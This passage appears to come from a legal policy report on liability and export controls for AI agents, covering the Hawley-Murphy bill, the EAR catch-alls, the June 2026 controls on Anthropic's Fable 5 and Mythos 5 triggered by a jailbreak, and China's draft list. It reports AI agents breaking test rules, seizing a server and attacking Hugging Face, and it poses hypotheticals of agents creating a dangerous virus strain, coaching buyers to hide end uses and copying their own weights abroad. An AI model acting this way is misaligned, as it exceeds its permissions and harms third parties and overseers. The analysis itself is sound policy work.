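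The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is the most direct attempt to close the gap. According to Roll Call, it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers face criminal as well as civil liability, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking if it knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of it.

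"Should have known" is a negligence standard, far lower than the intent the CFAA requires. The condition would also do little to limit the offence, because leading developers measure their models' hacking ability before release and so already know about it. Most cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable, which is how courts have long judged other dangerous products. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

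It is unclear whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described the bill as planned a day later.

Other proposals concern compensation. Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan had put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Ohm asked Congress to let people sue under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. LaCasse reports that Ohm also wants strict liability, but only for serious physical injury or death. Hugging Face could not have used the strict liability rule, since nobody was hurt.

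California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It creates no new duty, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other ground of liability, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law has no effect on federal crimes. In the bus-journey example, the software firm couldn't escape liability just by blaming its AI agent, but the university would still have to prove that the firm had been careless.

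By 30 September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its AI agents' attacks, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Kovacs also reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

### Judging conduct instead of intent

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offered a general answer before these incidents, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). If liability depends on intent, they argued, people could escape it by acting through software that has none. They would instead apply objective standards, which compare conduct with an external measure regardless of what anyone was thinking. One version presumes that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. Another imposes a duty of reasonable care, or strict liability. Each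 version puts the burden on the people who design, deploy and use the AI system.

The presumption would make a big difference in the Hugging Face case. A court would ask whether an attack on an outside company was a foreseeable result of restarting the tests on 7 July, after AI agents had reached the internet against the rules and seized a server. There is a good argument that it was. If the court agreed, OpenAI would count as having intended the attack, even though no one there had thought of it.

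Courts would also need evidence of what was foreseeable and what care the company took. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing this evidence from the AI system's observable characteristics. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They then map how developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm, so that a court can divide responsibility among them without making the AI system a legal person.

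These proxies are not equally good evidence of human fault. Safety architecture is the best evidence, because people decided to switch filters off and to rely on a shared package server. Goal-directedness is also some evidence about OpenAI, since the company trained its research model to be highly persistent, but training a model to persist is very different from intending it to hack. Foresight is the weakest evidence, because although an AI agent may have written that Hugging Face was out of bounds, nobody at OpenAI was reading its output as it worked.

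The main objection to objective standards is that they punish people who have done nothing blameworthy. Unlike an award of damages, a conviction condemns the defendant and can lead to prison, which is why the Model Penal Code makes so little use of strict liability. Under a strict rule, a company that sealed its test environment with great care but was defeated by a flaw nobody knew about would be as guilty as one that left the connection open by mistake.

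The objection is strong against strict criminal liability but much weaker against the other options. A negligence rule does require fault, but in the earlier decisions to build the test, switch off the filters and carry on after an alarm. Under strict civil liability, the company bears the cost of its risky activity even if it wasn't at fault, because otherwise that cost would fall on a stranger who got nothing from the activity. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find and fix such risks before release. On these arguments, civil liability could reasonably be strict or based on negligence, while criminal liability would require at least recklessness. The Hawley-Murphy bill would go further if it made developers criminally liable for what they merely should have known.

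Lowering the mental element would also leave open who within a company should answer for the harm. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and later charged the safety driver behind the wheel. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI would be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run.

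## How do export controls use an exporter's knowledge to catch dangerous transfers?

American export rules are easier to violate than the CFAA, which requires a prosecutor to show that the defendant meant to enter a computer. A seller interested only in money can violate the export rules by shipping to a buyer whose weapons work the seller knew about or deliberately avoided learning about.

### Lists, names and uses

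The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have three layers. The first is the Commerce Control List and its Country Chart. The second is a set of lists of named buyers. The best known is the Entity List, which covers organisations that BIS thinks are acting, or may well act, against American security or foreign-policy interests. Georgetown's CSET gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip company that allegedly tried to buy American goods for China's military modernisation. The third layer is the catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods headed for a prohibited use.

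Lists alone leave a gap, because a weapons programme also needs pumps, valves and ordinary laboratory equipment, and no government could list all of that without seriously disrupting normal trade. Selling such items is dangerous only if they will be used for weapons. According to CSET, the United States created the catch-all controls in the early 1990s to cover widely available items that were still useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

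BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) contains the three main catch-alls, which require exporters to get a licence if they "know" at the time of export that an item will go to a covered use. Section 744.2 covers nuclear explosives and certain other nuclear work, except in listed trusted countries. Section 744.3 covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres for countries of missile concern, and those of any range that would deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Section 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world.

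One clause of the missile rule goes further. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that the goods are for rockets or drones in a country of concern but cannot find out how far those rockets or drones can fly or what they will carry. The exporter must still know that the goods are going into a rocket or drone, but uncertainty about its range or payload does not remove the need for a licence.

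Section 744.6 controls what American people and companies do, even if no American goods are involved. They may not "support" these weapons programmes without a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines support broadly, to include performing any contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a prohibited use. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon. The law already forbids that, even if the model is free to download and no export rule covers it. In January 2021, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the restriction to support for military intelligence in certain countries. Section 744.22 places a matching restriction on exports to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries.

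### What counts as knowledge

In section 772.1, BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition covers both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

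The Model Penal Code's high-probability rule covers only existing facts, not future results. A seller who thinks it highly probable that a pump will end up in a missile therefore has knowledge under the EAR, but perhaps only recklessness under the Code. The EAR standard still doesn't cover negligence. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test, which might have caught a careless seller who never suspected anything, but the old wording was still in force in August 2026.

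NYU's Compliance and Enforcement blog reports that the high-probability wording has been in the export rules since 1996 and that American foreign-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988. In bribery cases, it matters mostly for companies whose middlemen pay the bribes. The standard has therefore long applied to people who act through others and avoid asking about their methods, though those intermediaries have been human.

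A seller rarely has direct evidence of what a customer is planning, so in practice much depends on warning signs, or red flags. BIS publishes a long list of them, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a customer turning down installation that is included in the price or giving a freight company as the final destination. A seller that sees no red flags can rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate, but one that sees a red flag has to inquire. If it finds a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or put the facts to BIS in a licence application, because shipping anyway risks a later finding that it had "knowledge".

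An exporter could try to evade this system by deliberately avoiding information about a sale, which the guidance calls self-blinding and forbids. For instance, a company may not tell its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing what the product is for, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. Under the guidance, BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm. A firm may count as blinding itself if it has no procedures for getting red flags to responsible senior officials.

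It is less clear when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. The guidance states at the outset that it doesn't change or interpret the regulations. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against a company called Amplifier Research, pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations settles when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off could give an exporter knowledge when the recipient might never have read it.

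### When the government supplies the knowledge

Under the catch-alls, BIS can also require a licence whatever the exporter knows or intends, by telling the company that a particular export, or any export of certain items to a certain buyer, now needs one. People in the trade call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* sets the test for section 744.4 as "an unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to" weapons work. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or authorise a specific notice, and a signed letter must follow any oral notice within two working days. These notices apply even to goods already in transit, which can go no further without a licence.

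The letter replaces the exporter's knowledge of a fact with the government's judgement of risk, so an exporter who honestly trusts the customer still has to stop. But a seller who already knew about the weapons programme can't use the lack of a letter from BIS as a defence.

The test is even looser for the activities of US persons, because BIS need only find that an activity "could involve" support for a prohibited use. CSET notes that BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict American support for advanced chip production in China, through a rule that applied to everyone instead of a letter to one company. BIS has since used the power to inform for AI models themselves, in a letter of June 2026.

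Other countries also have catch-alls, which SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes as covering unlisted software and technology for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 applies in the same two situations as the American rules. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item is or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs authorisation. If the exporter is aware of the intention without being told, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.

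An American exporter with knowledge automatically needs a licence, whereas a European one must report what it knows and wait for a decision on whether it needs one. The EU regulation doesn't define "aware", so it is less certain that awareness of a high probability is enough. But the regulation lets member states extend the control to exporters who have grounds for suspicion, and in those states the threshold is lower than the American one.

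### From weapons to headquarters

The knowledge standard works best when one seller deals with one buyer who has one plan. AI chips rarely fit that description. A manufacturer sells them to a data centre, which rents them to a customer, who trains a model. Other people then use the model in ways that nobody may have foreseen when the manufacturer shipped the chips.

In May 2025, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* applied the catch-alls to this chain. BIS warned that exporters may need a licence when they have "knowledge" that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Its examples were mostly about who the customer was. They included selling chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that it will train models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS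 added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

A chip seller can hardly know that an untrained, general-purpose model will help to design a missile. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to build enforcement cases on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge. BIS published 11 new red flags at the same time. One was a cloud provider that could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. This red flag in effect used the location of a customer's headquarters as a proxy for the customer's purpose. BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centres that could run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

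The controls also had a large loophole. A company that could not import American chips could often use them in a data centre elsewhere, because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to stop this.

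BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November while BIS collected comments. It requires a seller of advanced chips to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or owned by a parent there. The requirement applies whether or not the seller knows of a weapons use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt.

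This test is more workable than the one of 2025, because a seller can look up where a company has its headquarters but can only guess what a future model will do. However, the rule treats a harmless Chinese customer and a military one alike until somebody applies for a licence. For five countries with a higher risk of diversion, among them Malaysia and Singapore, BIS went further and required a licence based on the destination, regardless of what anyone knows about the end use, with an exclusion for American-owned companies.

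Neither measure was aimed at harm that starts with the AI system. The November rule would apply to an AI agent that rented computing power on its own initiative only if a company it restricts was operating the agent. The Hugging Face attack came from an American company's own tests and involved no foreign customer whose plans a seller could have known.

### One incubator, four sales

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a laboratory incubator, a heated cabinet for growing cultures, to a buyer abroad. The incubator is on no control list, and BIS would require a licence to export it to that country only because of its end use. Section 744.4 then determines whether the sale is legal.

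American officials can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving a mental element, and a federal appeals court accepted this strict liability in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export statute. (A criminal conviction requires wilfulness.) A listed item needs a licence whatever anybody knows, so a firm that ships one without a licence has broken the rule however innocent it was. The incubator needs a licence only if the seller has the relevant knowledge or BIS has sent a notice. Otherwise the sale is not a violation, and strict liability does not apply.

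| Sale | Who knows what | Is a licence needed? | Does strict civil liability fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer | The buyer wants to test food, and the seller has no reason to doubt it | No | There is no gap |
| Buyer with red flags | The buyer is making a weapon, and the seller notices warning signs but ships without asking | Yes, if officials infer knowledge from the ignored signs | Partly: officials need not also prove that the seller knew it was breaking the law |
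| Buyer's AI agent orders for a purpose that nobody at the firm holds | No person at either firm knows, and only the AI agent's records show the plan | No, unless BIS has sent a notice | Not for the sale, though possibly for a false statement |
| Seller's AI agent approves the sale unread | The buyer is making a weapon, and the seller's files contain warning signs that no employee has read | Disputed | Only if the unread files amount to knowledge |

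The existing rules handle the first two sales well. Even if a thief later takes the honest buyer's incubator for a weapons programme, the seller has not broken them, because the test applies at the time of export. In the second sale, the seller could have protected itself by asking a few questions.

In the third hypothetical sale, a foreign research company has asked an AI agent to find out why a vaccine fails against some strains of a virus. The agent decides to create a more dangerous strain and orders the incubator for that work. Nobody at the company asked for this, and the managers would have stopped it. The example also assumes that the work counts as developing a biological weapon, which is doubtful because the treaties banning such weapons define them largely by purpose.

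The red flags are unlikely to help the seller, because many describe a buyer who is evasive, vague or ignorant of the product. An AI agent can give exact specifications and a prompt, plausible answer to every question, and this one is ordering for a real laboratory. Asking a human at the company to confirm the order might not help either, since that person would truthfully describe vaccine research. The company could make a more useful check by comparing its AI agent's purchases and plans with the task it had set, but the American catch-all puts the duty to inquire on the seller.

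The wording of the rules would matter if the seller learned of the plan. Section 744.4 covers an item that "will be used" in developing a weapon, and an AI agent's use could fit those words even though no human wanted it. The European test is whether the item is "intended" for a weapon, and a lawyer could argue that nobody intended that use. An "is informed" letter could also block the American sale, because BIS needs only an unacceptable risk of the use, whatever its source. But BIS would first have to learn of the plan, which exists only in the records of a foreign company's software.

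The research company could be strictly liable for false statements in export paperwork. An older copy of the violations section, in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, forbids false or misleading statements in export control documents, including those made "indirectly through any other person", and does not specify a required state of mind. If the AI agent gave a false purpose and the seller repeated it in an official filing, BIS could argue that the company had made a false statement through the seller. BIS would have to persuade a court that the AI agent's words were the company's own. Even then, the penalty would be for the false statement and would come after the incubator had been exported.

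The fourth sale is closer to conduct the rules already cover. The buyer asked for delivery to a freight company, refused installation and gave two different accounts of its business. The seller's AI agent handled the messages and approved the order, and no employee saw the messages.

BIS would have a good argument. Its guidance requires a firm to inquire about red flags in information that "comes to your firm", and messages on the firm's own system fit that description. A manager who sets up automatic approval so that nobody has to look at awkward orders has blinded the firm just as much as one who tells the sales staff not to ask.

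The seller's best reply is that the guidance attributes an employee's knowledge to the firm, and an AI agent is not an employee. BIS defines a "person" as a human being, a firm, a government body or some other organisation, so software has no knowledge to attribute. The messages would then be like the tip-off that nobody read. This reply is strongest for a company that told its AI agent to refer every red flag to a human and tested that it did so, but whose agent once failed to refer one. Such a company did not avoid learning the facts. At worst it tested the agent negligently, and the definition of knowledge doesn't cover negligence.

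An AI agent with a sales target might also do the blinding itself. It could find that orders go through faster when it advises customers to leave out what the equipment is for. The rules forbid management to give that advice, but here management would neither have given it nor known of it, so the first such sale might fall outside the catch-all. But the agent's messages would still be in the company's records. A manager who read them and left the agent running unchanged would be disregarding known facts, and officials could infer knowledge if another suspicious order went out.

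## What happens when export controls are applied to an AI model itself?

In the incubator examples, an AI agent ordered an item or approved its sale. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced such controls on access to an AI model.

### From release to withdrawal

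Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect hacking requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

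At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), the letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

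The letter warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

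The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and said they were already known. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product under commercial pressure, but the government gave Congress little evidence to counter the result. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

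Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce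 can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### Is a prompt and its answer an export?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on servers. Their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, stay there, and users receive only the answers. To restrict ordinary users, Commerce therefore had to treat using a model as exporting it.

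BIS's past practice supports the opposite conclusion. In its opinions on remotely rented computing power, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export either, as long as no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that authority now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

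The argument about foreigners inside the United States depends on the word "release". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not release controlled technology or source code. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

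Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code, which people can read, from its object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. An engineer can do this laboriously, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if that risk doesn't make object code a release, the risk of distillation shouldn't make an answer one. The comparison holds only if distillation is also slow and inefficient, a technical question no court has examined.

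Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself. American rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify, and the user certainly receives it. But the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer. A ban on all foreign access also blocks harmless requests, such as those for cooking advice, so under this theory Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

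No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The November rule on remote access to chips also leaves the question open, because it controls the sale of the hardware and not its remote use.

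### Can a rule about military intelligence cover everyone abroad?

The letter cited two legal bases. The first, section 744.22, lets BIS send a notice if it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Section 744.22 covers only certain countries, but the letter applied worldwide, to a Canadian nurse as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its finding of risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The best argument for the worldwide scope is that section 744.22 is about diversion, and a military-intelligence service could work through an account opened in Toronto. That argument applies equally to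 accounts opened in Ohio, which the letter did not restrict.

Four House members from both parties questioned the other basis as well. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from other departments, which answers the complaint about section 744.22 but not the one about the Act.

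The strange scope may have a simpler explanation. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, which applies to foreigners. This is plausible because a jailbreak works equally well for an American, so an official worried about one would be unlikely to restrict users by nationality if a better legal tool were available.

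### The user the order had in mind

The letter reduces danger only if the danger comes from a foreign user. Suppose the analyst in the bus-journey example is an American in Chicago whose AI agent runs on Fable 5. Under the letter, nobody would need a licence for any step of the analyst's task, including the break-in.

The shutdown did prevent such incidents, since an AI agent can't break into anything while its model is off. But the only reason Anthropic turned the model off for Americans was that it couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that could check nationality would have kept serving the analyst.

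OpenAI's experience that summer shows that vetting customers can do little here. In late June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. But the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, came from OpenAI's own tests, so even perfect vetting would not have prevented it.

The UK tests are a harder case because AISI is a foreign body. If the June controls had still applied, AISI would have needed a licence or an exemption to use Mythos 5, and without one the model could not have taken its 17 unsanctioned actions. But officials would have asked whether a British government institute was likely to pass the model to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. They would presumably have decided it was unlikely and allowed the tests.

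The classifier that Anthropic added to get the controls lifted may be more useful than the controls were. Classifiers screen requests and outputs regardless of the user's nationality. One that blocks exploit code might also stop the analyst's AI agent if it starts writing some without being asked. It would not help in tests like OpenAI's, which run with reduced safeguards. The promise to report "malicious activity" is less clearly useful, since a company could honestly decide that an intrusion nobody intended was not malicious.

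### Answers that nobody decided to export

A model can also produce controlled information without anyone having planned it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment. A former State Department analyst who had assessed whether items fell under the department's arms-export rules helped judge the answers. Without a jailbreak, every model answered plain questions with information that those rules would probably control in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the tests don't show that the information would work.

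The arms rules and the EAR both define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Published information is exempt, but a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and a private reply to one user isn't publication either.

It is less obvious who the exporter is. A user abroad is the recipient, so Just Security's article identifies the exporter as the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. Controlled technical data, unlike the incubator, is on a list, and strict civil liability requires no intent or knowledge. The company could therefore owe a penalty for an answer that none of its staff requested, read or expected, even if a user had tricked the model into giving it.

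Developers can't easily comply with export controls. Deciding whether one document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, both of which users can fake. Blocking whole subjects, such as aerospace or advanced manufacturing, would make the models useless to many legitimate engineers. Just Security's article therefore recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies and consider what foreign models already offer.

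An AI agent adds a further difficulty because it can choose the recipient. Suppose an American engineering firm asks an AI agent to collect quotes for machining a part. To get an accurate price, the agent works out controlled design data and emails it to a workshop abroad. No employee chose to send the data or knew that it existed, but the firm may still have made an illegal export. Export law can therefore apply to harm that no human intended, but only if the information is on a control list and the recipient is foreign.

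### China's draft list

China proposed controlling a list of technologies instead of sending a letter to one company. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, in four groups: large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

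The catalogue was still a draft when public comment closed on 15 November, but part of the scheme took effect immediately. Until a final version is in force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. The company has to give the recipient and the intended use on the registration form, so purpose still matters even though the list determines what is covered.

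China's Ministry of Commerce said in an official Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. The draft catalogue would ban the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It lists AI agents separately from models and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), would ban exports of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs. That ban depends on whom the agent serves, regardless of how it tends to behave.

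China's position on remote access is the opposite of the one in Lutnick's letter. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a server abroad meets that test, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface doesn't. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas.

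| Situation | US letter of 12 June | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer installs the model on a server abroad | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if the model is restricted, with automatic approval in some lower-risk cases |
| A user abroad sends prompts to a server at home | Needs a licence | Not covered |
| A foreign employee uses the model at the developer's head office | Needs a licence | Apparently not covered, since nothing leaves China |
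| A citizen's AI agent breaks into a server at home without being told to | Not covered | Not covered |

The ministry's stated reasons cover more than its rules do. It mentions misuse by non-state groups and malicious organisations, but it also says that AI must always remain under human control and mentions the risk of losing that control. An AI agent that breaks into a university for an innocent user is a small example of losing control, but the draft wouldn't apply to it, whether the agent is used inside China or abroad through an app.

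### Control of the weights

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and a person can copy them from one country to another. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, such a control would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, who might include those best able to fix a safety problem.

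Limiting who holds a model's weights is still useful against undirected harm, because the holders can turn the model off. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours, and OpenAI ended all use of its research model in July. Neither company could have done this if thousands of strangers had been running copies with the safeguards removed. A licensing authority can slow the spread of weights and ask for better security in return for permission, as Commerce did before it withdrew the June controls.

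None of this works once a developer has published the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers then lose control of them and that export rules can help only at the right chokepoints. The Chinese draft would do little to slow the spread of open models, because it exempts technology that is already public and offers almost immediate approval to companies that want to open-source AI technology.

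Some commentators want to control how people use models instead. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) thinks regulators are already moving that way, asking who may use a model, under what conditions and for what purposes. Reddie points out that this makes companies judge their customers' intentions. The bus-journey analyst, however, had innocent intentions.

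If weights went back on the control list, export law might cover an AI agent's own decision to copy its weights to a server abroad. The agent would have moved a listed item across a border, and BIS could seek a civil penalty from the developer without proving that anyone there wanted or expected it. That would give developers a good reason to guard the weights against their own models as well as against thieves. But an AI agent can do a great deal of damage over the internet without its weights leaving the country.

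## Do the bans on biological and chemical weapons cover substances designed by AI?

In the incubator example, a vaccine company's AI agent decided to create a more dangerous strain of a virus. American export rules would restrict the sale only if that work counted as developing a biological weapon, which depends largely on the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty entered into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997. Both treaties define a weapon mainly by its purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion, instead of banning a fixed list of substances.

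This makes it easy for the treaties to cover previously unknown substances, but it is much less clear how they apply to a substance that no human intended to create.

### Why negotiators chose purpose over a list

Chlorine purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Banning it outright would shut down waterworks, while leaving it off a treaty's list would permit a proven weapon. Negotiators on nuclear missiles rarely have this problem, because missiles have few civilian uses. The Trench's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, part of a blog series on disarmament, notes that the 1991 strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union has an annex with 124 defined terms. When a treaty must also cover civilian industry, its drafters define weapons by purpose.

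Lists also go out of date. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not then on any of the chemical treaty's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon because the attackers had no permitted purpose for it. Governments agreed to add Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

These lists, called schedules, identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", according to the treaty text published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Governments have to declare certain activities involving scheduled chemicals, and OPCW inspectors can visit the plants. An unscheduled chemical is still a weapon if somebody makes it to poison people, but inspectors are less likely to come across it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisory board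 warned that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons fall outside current controls, and that some may be just as lethal. The biological weapons treaty has no schedules or inspectors.

### Designs that no list contains

Published research leaves little doubt that AI can design substances that are not on any control list. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported altering a commercial drug-discovery model. According to the OPCW's AI group, the altered model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong.

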